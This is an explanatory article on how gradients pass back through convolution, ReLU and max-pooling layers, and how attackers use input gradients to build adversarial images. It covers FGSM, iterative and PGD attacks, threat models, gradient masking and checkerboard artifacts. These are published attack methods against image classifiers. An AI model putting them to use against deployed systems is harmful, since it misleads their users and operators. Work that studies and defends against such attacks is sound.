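# Backpropagation through convolution, ReLU and max-pooling, and what it means for gradient-based attacks

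## What is a gradient, and how does an attacker use one?

Backpropagation calculates how fast a neural network's error rises or falls as each number inside the network changes. To train the network, engineers repeatedly move each number a little in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculation works for the network's inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. An attacker can therefore use it to look for a change to the photograph that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network answer wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that such changes exist, and that a change made for one network can also fool another trained on a different part of the data.

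In image networks, the gradient that reaches the input depends heavily on three kinds of layer. As the gradient travels back from the error, convolution spreads it, ReLU stops part of it, and max-pooling passes it only to the largest value in each small window. Here, "gradient routing" refers to what these layers do by themselves. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for a training method that masks gradients on purpose.

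### A small image classifier

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits. Its input is a 28 by 28 greyscale image, and each pixel is a number between 0 and 1.

The first layer is a convolution. It slides a small grid of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, across the image. The grid is often 3 by 3. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Because it reuses the same grid everywhere, it needs far fewer weights than a layer that connects every output value to every input value. For a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a fully connected layer like that would need around $10^{13}$ weights, according to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024).

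The next step, ReLU (rectified linear unit), acts on each number separately. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, where the input $z$ is called the unit's pre-activation. Max-pooling then divides the grid into windows, often 2 by 2, and keeps the largest value from each. Practical networks repeat these steps many times and use many grids of weights in parallel, each producing its own output grid, or channel.

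The last layer is linear: each of its ten outputs is a weighted sum of all the values that reach it, plus a constant. These ten scores, one per digit, are the logits. They can be any numbers at all, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The cross-entropy loss measures the error as $L = -\log p_t$, where $t$ is the true class. The loss is 0.36 if the network gives the true digit a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

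### The chain rule, run backwards

A derivative is a rate of change. If the loss has a derivative of 30 with respect to some number, raising that number by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.3. A gradient is the list of derivatives with respect to a set of numbers, such as all the pixels or all the weights.

A network with a single weight shows how the calculation works. Let $u = wx$ and $L = (u - 1)^2$, with input $x = 2$ and weight $w = 3$, so that $u = 6$ and $L = 25$. The loss changes at a rate of $2(u - 1) = 10$ per unit of $u$, and $u$ changes at a rate of $w = 3$ per unit of $x$. By the chain rule, the loss changes at a rate of $10 \times 3 = 30$ per unit of $x$. As a check, $x = 2.01$ gives $L = 25.3009$, an increase of about $30 \times 0.01$. The calculation for the weight reuses the 10. Since $u$ changes at a rate of $x = 2$ per unit of $w$, the loss changes at a rate of $10 \times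 2 = 20$ per unit of $w$.

That 10 is the backward signal: the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output. In a network with $K$ layers, write the output of layer $k$ as $h_k = f_k(h_{k-1}, w_k)$, with $h_0 = x$ the image, and write $\delta_k$ for the backward signal that layer $k$ receives, one number for each number in $h_k$. Backpropagation then applies two rules at every layer, starting from the last:

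$$\delta_{k-1} = \left(\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)^{\!\top} \delta_k \qquad\qquad g_k = \left(\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^{\!\top} \delta_k$$

The first gives the signal passed to the layer below, and the second gives the gradient for the layer's own weights. The matrices in brackets are the layer's derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input (or per weight). Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input or weight.

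The signal at the logits is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is $p_j - 1$ for the true class and $p_j$ for every other class. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the signal is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, so raising the true logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. A network that assigns the true class a probability close to 1 therefore starts its backward pass with a signal close to zero.

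Multiplying from the loss towards the input takes fewer operations than multiplying from the input towards the loss, because each step multiplies a vector by a matrix rather than two matrices together. For $K$ layers of width $D$, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) puts the number of operations on the order of $KD^2$ when starting from the loss and $KD^3$ when starting from the input, a factor of a thousand when each layer holds a thousand values.

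Software never builds the derivative matrices. A linear layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, so its derivative with respect to those weights would have a billion entries. Backpropagation needs only the product $\delta h^\top$, which multiplies each entry of the backward signal $\delta$ by each entry of the layer's input $h$ and has a million entries. The product for the layer below is $W^\top \delta$, with the same weights $W$ as in the forward pass. For ReLU, the matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal, so an element-by-element multiplication replaces it. A program therefore needs only one function for each type of layer, which takes a backward signal and returns the product. This function is called a vector-Jacobian product, after the Jacobian, the derivative matrix it avoids building.

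*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) treats backpropagation as a special case of a general method called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. The method needs extra memory because the program must finish the forward pass and store the intermediate values before it can start the backward pass. The backward pass uses those values to determine which pre-activations were negative for this particular image and which position in each pooling window held the largest value. Both may change with the image, so a gradient is strictly valid only for the input at which it was computed.

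The gradient takes little computation. For polynomials, Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that computing the whole gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function, however many inputs there are. Estimating the gradient by nudging each number in the image up and down and measuring the change in loss would take two forward passes per number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so one gradient would take 301,056 forward passes.

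### Two gradients from one pass

The backward pass produces the weight gradients $g_1, \dots, g_K$, which training uses to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It also produces the input gradient $\delta_0$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the image. Attackers need this second output, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* describes as typically not needed outside generative modelling. They keep the weights fixed and change the image in the direction that raises the loss.

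### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake. This definition is too loose to test, so in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to first state a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular one.

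The attacker's capability is usually a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Under the most common rule, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 1/255 is one level. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Changes this small should not alter an image's true label. A real attacker has no reason to respect such a rule, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They defend it because a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

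In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's architecture and weights, so they can run backpropagation on it. A black-box attacker has neither. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, divide black-box attacks into two kinds. A query-based attack sends many inputs to the target and estimates the gradient from the outputs. A transfer attack computes gradients on another network, called the source model, uses them to make an adversarial image, and then tries that image on the target.

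Transfer attacks are a weaker threat than white-box attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 95% against transfer attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% and 64% respectively. Carlini and colleagues still want evaluations to assume white-box access, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, in which the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

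### One step, or many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the image. If $g$ is the input gradient and $r$ the change to the image, then

$$L(x + r) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i r_i$$

Each pixel contributes its own term, and each $r_i$ must stay between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The best choice is to spend the full budget on every pixel, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

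$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the true label. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than before, and this is the heart of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Take a linear score over those 150,528 numbers, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. A budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 47. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out, and typically shifts it by about 0.12.

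With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on images of digits, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and of a deeper network to 89.4%. But FGSM's straight-line assumption holds exactly only for linear models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that works.

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM:

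$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_n, y)\big)\Big)$$

The clipping moves any pixel outside the budget, or outside the range of valid brightness, back to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took ten steps for a budget of eight levels. Guo and colleagues compared FGSM with I-FGSM by making adversarial examples on VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$. FGSM fooled VGG-19 on 66.68% of images and I-FGSM on 99.96%. The same images fooled a different network, a wide ResNet, at rates of 39.52% and 64.32%, respectively.

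Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard. Its update is the same, with the clipping step written as a projection $\Pi$ onto the set $S$ of permitted images:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_{S}\Big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_n, y)\big)\Big)$$

For a per-pixel budget, projecting and clipping are the same operation. In practice, PGD differs in its starting point. It usually begins at a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker runs it from several such points and keeps the result that is worst for the model. If the budget instead limits the total length of the change, the attack divides the gradient by its length rather than taking the sign of each component.

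Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, even though the end points were far apart. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only input gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

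The same paper also turned the attack into a way of training, with the objective

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{r \in R} L(w, x + r, y) \Big]$$

where $R$ is the set of permitted changes. PGD handles the inner maximum with input gradients, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum with weight gradients, computed on the images that PGD has just produced. This is adversarial training.

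### Why surviving an attack proves little

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this for a large network, and the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack and budget, which can be too high but never too low. If an attack fools a model on 60 out of 100 images, those 60 failures are certain because the attacker can produce the altered images. The attack may have missed changes that would fool the model on some of the other 40, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

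PGD can lower accuracy much further than FGSM. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked a wide ResNet that classified 91.65% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a budget of 4/255, its accuracy fell to 21.90% under FGSM and 0.02% under PGD.

Mathematical certificates give a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy, though often one far below the true value. RobustBench uses attacks, which give an upper limit. It tries to tighten that limit with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: two variants of PGD, a third method that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one that uses no gradients. Each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

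The gradient-free attack is included to catch gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attack, even though images well within the perturbation budget can fool it. Carlini and colleagues use gradient masking to explain why running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough. An attacker who suspects masking can often get a usable gradient by estimating it from the model's outputs on queries or by differentiating a different loss function.

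## What does a convolution do to the gradient?

The backward function of a convolution takes the signal δ and returns the gradients for the filter and the bias, along with the signal for the layer below. We can derive all three by writing out the formula for a single output and noting where each weight, bias and input value appears in it.

### The three formulas

Two settings affect the formulas. The stride, $s$, is the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the grid. The padding, $p$, is the number of rows and columns of zeros the layer adds to each side of its input. Without padding, every layer trims the edges. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5 by 5 filters, which shrink a 240 by 240 image to 200 by 200, removing 30% of it.

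A real layer also has several input channels (red, green and blue in the first layer) and several output channels, with a separate grid of weights for every pair. The pre-activation in output channel $d$ at position $(i, j)$ is

$$z_{d,i,j} = b_d + \sum_c \sum_{u,v} w_{d,c,u,v}\; x_{c,\;si+u-p,\;sj+v-p}$$

where $c$ runs over the input channels, $u$ and $v$ run over the rows and columns of the filter, and all counting starts at 0. The bias $b_d$ is a constant that the layer adds to every output in channel $d$. Any $x$ that falls in the padding is zero.

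Each weight appears in every output of its channel, multiplied each time by whichever input value lies beneath it. The chain rule adds up these contributions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{d,c,u,v}} = \sum_{i,j} \delta_{d,i,j}\; x_{c,\;si+u-p,\;sj+v-p}$$

The weight gradient is therefore a sum over all positions of the backward signal times the patch of input under the filter. In the digit classifier, a 3 by 3 filter without padding fits into a 28 by 28 image at 676 positions, so each weight's gradient has 676 terms. The bias appears in the same outputs with a multiplier of 1, which leaves only the sum of the signals:

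$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_d} = \sum_{i,j} \delta_{d,i,j}$$

An input value appears only in the outputs whose filter covers it, but it does so in every output channel. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{c,m,n}} = \sum_d \sum_{i,j} \delta_{d,i,j}\; w_{d,c,\;m+p-si,\;n+p-sj}$$

where $w$ counts as zero if its row or column number falls outside the filter. In the first layer this is the input gradient, and in any later layer it is the signal for the layer below.

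Software can compute all of this with ordinary matrix products. In *Gradient Calculation*, Lin (2020) copies every patch of the input into a column of one large matrix $\Phi$, so the forward pass is $W\Phi$ plus the bias. With the signals arranged in a matrix $\Delta$, the weight gradient is $\Delta\Phi^\top$, and $W^\top\Delta$ gives one patch-shaped block of gradient for each position. The program adds each block back into the place its patch came from and discards whatever lands on the padding. By Lin's count, the three products take the same order of work, but an attacker can skip $\Delta\Phi^\top$ because the attack doesn't need the weight gradient.

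### Running the filter in reverse

A one-dimensional case shows what the third formula does. Take five inputs, a filter $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$, stride 1 and no padding. Leaving out the bias, the three outputs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \\ z_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_2 & w_3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & w_1 & w_2 & w_3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & w_1 & w_2 & w_3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \\ x_4 \\ x_5 \end{pmatrix}$$

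The backward pass multiplies the signal by the transpose of the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 & 0 & 0 \\ w_2 & w_1 & 0 \\ w_3 & w_2 & w_1 \\ 0 & w_3 & w_2 \\ 0 & 0 & w_3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 \\ \delta_2 \\ \delta_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} w_1\delta_1 \\ w_2\delta_1 + w_1\delta_2 \\ w_3\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + w_1\delta_3 \\ w_3\delta_2 + w_2\delta_3 \\ w_3\delta_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

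The columns of the matrix on the left are three copies of the filter, each one step lower than the last. The product multiplies each copy by its signal and adds the results. Fleuret's lecture slides *Transposed convolutions* describe this operation as a weighted sum of translated filters. In their example, the filter $(1, 2, -1)$ and the signals $(2, 3, 0, -1)$ give $(2, 7, 4, -4, -2, 1)$, so four signals become six.

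The rows of the same matrix show an ordinary convolution with the filter in reverse order. The middle row is $w_3, w_2, w_1$, and the other rows are the same sequence, shifted and cut off at the edges. At stride 1, the backward pass therefore pads the signal with zeros and slides the flipped filter over it. In two dimensions, the flip reverses both rows and columns, which rotates the filter by 180 degrees. For a filter of width $k$ and forward padding $p$, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the backward padding as $k - p - 1$. For example, a width-3 filter with one pixel of forward padding also needs one pixel of padding in the backward pass.

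A stride of 2 removes every other row from the forward matrix. In the example above, $z_2$ disappears, and the backward pass gives the same answer as at stride 1 with $\delta_2 = 0$. For stride $s$, the gradient can be computed by inserting $s - 1$ zeros between neighbouring signals and then convolving with the flipped filter at stride 1. *EcoFlow* (2022), a design for low-power training hardware, describes the calculation this way. Most software skips the multiplications by zero.

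The name "transposed convolution" comes from the transposed matrix. Some researchers call the operation "deconvolution". This is misleading because the operation restores the size of the input but not its values, so it doesn't undo the convolution.

As the signal travels back, the copies of the filter overlap and cover more positions. With width-3 filters, a single signal spreads over three positions after one layer. After $L$ layers it covers $1 + 2L$ positions at stride 1 and $2^{L+1} - 1$ at stride 2, according to the lecture slides *Convolutional neural networks*. After five layers, that is 11 positions at stride 1 and 63 at stride 2.

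### Why convolution causes no switching

The formula for the signal passed down contains the weights and δ but not $x$, so the layer's derivative matrix is the same for every image. A network of only convolutions and linear layers would therefore have a single linear region, and its input gradient could change between images only if the signal at the logits changed. In a real network the gradient can also change abruptly, because of ReLU and max-pooling.

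The weight gradient, by contrast, contains $x$ but not the weights. Training therefore has to store each convolution's input for the backward pass, while an attack only has to store which ReLU units were off and which position held the maximum in each pooling window.

### How many outputs touch each pixel

A convolution passes back the gradient from every output, but some input positions receive gradient from more outputs than others. The number of filter copies that cover a position depends on the filter's width and stride. Along one axis, away from the borders, a width-3 filter at stride 2 covers each even position twice, with its two outer weights, and each odd position once, with its middle weight. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so a 3 by 3 filter at stride 2 covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once.

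| Filter width | Stride | Outputs per position, one axis | Outputs per position, two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 or 1 | 4, 2, 2 or 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 or 3 | 16, 12, 12 or 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 or 0 | 1, 0, 0 or 0 |

Each input pixel feeds the same number of outputs only if the stride divides the filter width. When it doesn't, the imbalance is smaller for wider filters. At stride 2, the best-covered pixels feed 1.8 times as many outputs as the worst-covered with a 7 by 7 filter, and 4 times as many with a 3 by 3 filter.

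Borders add a second kind of unevenness. With a 3 by 3 filter at stride 1, a pixel well inside the image contributes to nine outputs. A corner pixel contributes to only one without padding and to four with one pixel of padding (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020, *Mind the Pad*). Two pixels of padding would raise this to nine, but the grid would then grow at every layer. These differences between pixels multiply from layer to layer.

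To see the combined effect, Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight in a network to 1 and computed the gradient of the summed last convolutional layer with respect to the image. The gradient at each pixel counts the paths from that pixel to the output. For ResNets, which add each block's input to its output through a shortcut, the map showed a checkerboard in the interior and faded towards the edges. The map doesn't account for the actual weights, which may strengthen or weaken the pattern.

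Stride can also make the padding uneven. If a 3 by 3 filter moves at stride 2 over a 6 by 6 input with one pixel of padding, it never reaches the padding on the right or at the bottom. Along one axis, it covers the six pixels 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 times. With a width of 5, the counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, which is symmetric. ImageNet classifiers usually take images 224 pixels wide, which causes this problem at all five layers of a ResNet that shrink the grid. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on images padded to 225 pixels, and accuracy rose in all five, by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points.

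The last row of the table is the extreme case. A 1 by 1 filter at stride 2 uses only one position in four, so the other three quarters receive zero gradient. The original ResNet-50 has this filter at the start of both the main path and the shortcut in its downsampling blocks, and both skip the same positions. The zeros are correct derivatives, because changing a skipped value has no effect on the output.

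He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the lost positions reduce accuracy. Moving the stride to the 3 by 3 filter in the main path raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.21% to 76.66%. Averaging each 2 by 2 window in the shortcut, then applying a 1 by 1 filter at stride 1, added about 0.3 percentage points more.

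In the original ResNet-50, the skipped positions are in hidden layers, and the wider filters below them spread the surviving signals out again, so it doesn't follow that three quarters of an image's pixels have a zero input gradient. The network's first layer, a 7 by 7 filter at stride 2, covers every pixel away from the borders at least nine times. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) still attributes noise in images reconstructed by gradient descent from a network's internal values to the skipped positions.

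### Checkerboards in the gradient

Images made by neural networks often contain a fine checkerboard pattern. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced it to the transposed convolutions that generators commonly use to enlarge a small grid. These can overlap unevenly, so some pixels receive more contributions than others. The backward pass of a convolution is also a transposed convolution, so they concluded that it can produce the same pattern in the gradient.

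The pattern can appear even when every pixel contributes to the same number of outputs. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example with a 2 by 2 filter at stride 2, whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel contributes to exactly one output, through the weight that matches its position in the block. If the gradient at every output is 1, three pixels in each block of four get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets −1, and this repeats across the image.

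The inserted zeros cause the pattern. At stride 2, a row of equal signals 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. That row is the sum of a constant 0.5 and a wave that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, the highest frequency a row of pixels can represent. The filter multiplies the constant by $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$ and the wave by $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, up to a sign. For the filter $(1, 1, 1)$, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. For $(1, 2, 1)$, the wave cancels and every position gets 2.

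The forward version of this effect is called aliasing in signal processing. Keeping every second value makes some fast waves indistinguishable from slow ones. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) analyses strided convolutions as a filter followed by this sampling. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) proves that the input patterns a strided convolution is most sensitive to can be written as mixtures of the waves that the sampling merges. An attacker who follows the gradient of such a layer will therefore tend to add fast and slow waves to the input together.

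In principle, training could find filters like $(1, 2, 1)$ that cancel the pattern. Odena and colleagues found that image generators struggle to learn such filters, and that even generators with evenly overlapping filters often learn weights that produce similar artifacts. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that the pattern also affects training, because a classifier with strided layers updates its filters and biases using gradients that contain it.

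Odena and colleagues showed in two experiments that the pattern affects images. The first involved DeepDream, a Google program that uses input gradients to alter a picture so that it activates chosen parts of a network more strongly. Severe artifacts appeared when the picture stayed in the same position at every step, and shifting it at each step reduced them. In the second, they trained image generators using gradients from another network, the discriminator. The generated images had strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

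Herdt and colleagues measured how much of the gradient's roughness comes from stride. They kept the forward pass unchanged, but at each strided convolution except the first they averaged four copies of the backward signal, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. This reduced the total variation of the gradient in hidden layers, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, by 19.5% on average over four networks and by 13.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the remaining variation must be real structure, and some comes from other layers. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces the high frequencies in a ResNet-50's gradients mainly to max-pooling.

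The averaged gradient looks cleaner but isn't more accurate. Herdt and colleagues blanked out the pixels ranked most important in each map and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. With the attribution method DeepLift, the averaged maps scored 16.2% worse on this test than the unaltered ones. The network depends more on some positions than on others, so smoothing out the difference loses information. In the same study, example maps for a ResNet-34 had strong checkerboards in the hidden layers but were smooth at the input, which is where an attacker reads the gradient.

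### Do the patterns help an attacker?

Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, since small changes to a few heavily weighted pixels could have large effects. They said they had not investigated this.

Under a linear approximation, whether a concentrated gradient helps an attack depends on the budget. With a per-pixel budget, FGSM's predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is the same for even and concentrated gradients with the same total. With a budget on the total length of the change, the predicted rise is $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, which is larger when the gradient is concentrated. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 4, 2, 2 and 1, the coverage pattern of a 3 by 3 filter at stride 2. The predicted rise is $5\varepsilon$, 11% more than the $4.5\varepsilon$ they would give if each had a gradient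 of 2.25. If the total of 9 fell on one pixel, the rise would be $9\varepsilon$. Uneven coverage alone therefore gives a modest advantage in the common case under a length budget, and none under the per-pixel budgets that most benchmarks use.

Comparisons between architectures suggest that stride is a weakness, but they don't separate the checkerboard from other causes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) argues that strided convolutions give no protection, whereas stride-1 convolutions followed by average-pooling do. Average-pooling over a 2 by 2 window passes a quarter of the signal back to each of the four positions, which makes the gradient both even and smaller. Tests with 20 trained networks per architecture agreed with the paper's prediction, but the paper's explanation is that the gradient is smaller, not that it is even.

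*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) reports that a network with max-pooling was more robust to FGSM than versions that replaced the max-pooling with strided or width-1 convolutions. FGSM takes only one step, though, and may simply work less well as an attack on a network with max-pooling.

*From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020) found that different attacks on the same architecture leave similar periodic artifacts in their perturbations, which suggests that the artifacts depend on the network rather than the attack. It lists incorrect downsampling, transposed convolutions and image resizing inside the network as possible causes, but does not establish which is responsible.

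*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) made 1,000 copies of each image with different random noise and summed the resulting perturbations. Faint checkerboards appeared, and stronger noise made them clearer but also changed their period. The architecture fixes the spacing of a stride grid, so stride alone doesn't explain the change. One possibility is that a different layer dominates the pattern when the noise is stronger.

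The closest recent measurement is in *The Scissors Effect* (2026), which tests how stable input gradients are by averaging the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly altered copies. A score of 1 means they all point the same way. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored 0.64, while robust models scored 0.98 to 1.00. Averaging the gradient over randomly resized copies of the image smooths a noisy gradient but disturbs one that is already stable.

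This score can't isolate the effect of stride, because a stride grid stays in the same place when the image changes slightly. A gradient could have a strong checkerboard and still score close to 1. Herdt and colleagues' shifted averaging removed 18.7% of the hidden-layer variation in an adversarially robust ResNet-50, more than in the ordinary one. Random resizing moves the image relative to the grid, much like DeepDream's shifts, so it could suppress a checkerboard as well as the noise the score detects.

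## What does ReLU let through, and what does it stop?

ReLU's derivative is 1 when a unit's pre-activation $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. At exactly zero it has no derivative, and software returns a fixed value. In the backward pass, the layer multiplies each entry of the signal by the derivative of the matching unit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = m_i \,\delta_i \qquad\qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

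The zeros and ones $m_i$ form a mask. Suppose four units have pre-activations $(2, -1, 0.5, -3)$ and receive the signal $(0.4, -0.7, -0.1, 0.9)$. The mask is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, so the layer below gets $(0.4, 0, -0.1, 0)$.

ReLU removes negative values in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it passes or stops a signal based only on the sign of the unit's pre-activation. A negative signal, like the −0.1 above, gets through if the unit is on, and a large positive signal stops if the unit is off. The size of the pre-activation has no effect, so a unit at 0.001 passes on its whole signal and one at −0.001 passes on nothing.

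The weights leading into and out of an off unit also get zero gradient. The gradient of an incoming weight is its input times the masked signal, which is zero. The gradient of an outgoing weight is a later unit's signal times the off unit's output, which is also zero. This holds for a single image, but training averages the gradient over a batch, and a unit that is off for one image is often on for others.

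### Linear regions

Take a network with two hidden layers, and write each mask as a matrix $D_k$ with the zeros and ones on its diagonal. The logits are

$$s = W_3 D_2 \big( W_2 D_1 ( W_1 x + b_1 ) + b_2 \big) + b_3$$

Convolutions fit this form too, since each one multiplies its input by a large matrix full of repeated weights. Running backwards through the same product gives the input gradient:

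$$\nabla_x L = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 W_3^\top (p - e_t)$$

where $p - e_t$ is the signal at the logits, with $e_t$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Multiplying this out gives a sum over all paths from a pixel to a logit. A path with even one off unit on it contributes nothing. If half the units in each layer were on, independently of one another, about one path in a thousand would survive ten layers.

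The weights are the same for every image, so the product of weights and masks changes only when a unit switches on or off. Until then, the logits are a linear function of the image plus a constant. For example, the network $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ has two linear regions, which meet at zero. The slope is 1 for positive $x$, where only the first unit is on, and −1 for negative $x$, where only the second is on.

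In a larger network, each pre-activation is also linear in the image as long as the earlier masks stay fixed, so a unit keeps its sign wherever a linear inequality holds. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, describe the region around an image as the set of points that satisfy these inequalities for every hidden unit. This set is convex, so a straight line between two images in the same region never leaves it. Shortcuts and average-pooling keep the network piecewise linear, and so does max-pooling, according to *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018).

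The number of regions can be very large. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves that a fully connected network with $n$ hidden layers of width $k$ and $m$ inputs has at most on the order of $k^{mn}$ activation patterns, meaning combinations of on and off units. Depth can raise the number sharply, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) attributes to the way deep networks apply the same later computation to many separate parts of the input space. By a formula quoted in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 30 units can produce at most 466 regions, while one with two inputs and three layers of ten units can produce at least 1,400. These figures concern the maximum over all possible weights, and real networks can fall far short of it, as the title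 of *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) suggests.

For an attacker, the distance to the nearest edge of the region matters more than the count. By the same reasoning as for FGSM, a per-pixel change of $\varepsilon$ can move a pre-activation $z_j$ by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial z_j / \partial x_i|$ within the region. The smallest change that reaches the edge is therefore

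$$\varepsilon_{\text{edge}} = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\sum_i |\partial z_j / \partial x_i|}$$

with the minimum taken over all hidden units. Suppose a unit in the digit classifier has a pre-activation of 0.2, and its derivative with respect to each of the 784 pixels is 0.05 in size. The sum is 39.2, so a change of 0.005 per pixel, little more than one brightness level, is enough to turn the unit off.

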